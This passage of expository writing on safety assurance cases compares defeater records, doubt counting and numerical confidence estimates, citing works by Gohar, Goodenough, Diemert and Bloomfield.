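An assessor can learn more from how the team looked for doubts. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each defeater that includes who found it and how. They derived 16 criteria for such records from 46 publications and their own experience. They warn that poor documentation makes it possible to game an audit and project false confidence. They have tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet tested them with users.

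Counting doubts also gives them all equal weight, so a missing dimension that could conceal a fatal weakness counts the same as a trivial mistake in a log. The count also depends on how the doubts are worded. If the developers replace the doubt about labels with nine doubts, one for each dimension, their 3|5 becomes 11|13 without any new evidence.

Goodenough and colleagues answer that the total is not very interesting and that readers should look at the doubts that remain. Two remain in both versions. But the developers could merge them into one doubt, that the search did not cover something that happens in operation. The wording matters less in Assurance 2.0, because a single open doubt leaves the claim unsupported. Gohar and colleagues would have developers record the severity, likelihood and scope of each doubt, and the risk that remains after they have addressed it. An assessor can then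 judge importance directly, without a count.

The last objection is that confidence numbers can look more precise than the evidence justifies. Diemert and colleagues report that two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), tried to reproduce published examples of confidence calculations and mostly failed or got implausible results. Diemert and colleagues also interviewed 19 practitioners, who preferred methods without numbers and most often gained confidence through reviews, defeaters and checklists. The interviewers recruited them through their own professional networks, so the sample may not be typical of the field.

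Some proponents of numerical confidence estimates claim less for them than critics assume. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats the Assurance 2.0 position that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate confidence by adding up doubts, so five sub-claims with 95% confidence each give only 75% for the claim above them. They use the result to show developers which parts of the argument need more work and to help them match effort to risk, not to decide whether a system is acceptable.

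How much to trust such a number depends on where it comes from. The uncertainty of 0.083 for people in fog comes from 22 observations, which an assessor can check. A developer who assigned 90% confidence to the claim that the nine dimensions are complete would have no comparable observations to support that figure, yet the calculation would combine the two as if they were the same kind of number. Developers should therefore use numbers only for doubts that data can reduce, and describe doubts about missing dimensions and future operation in words.
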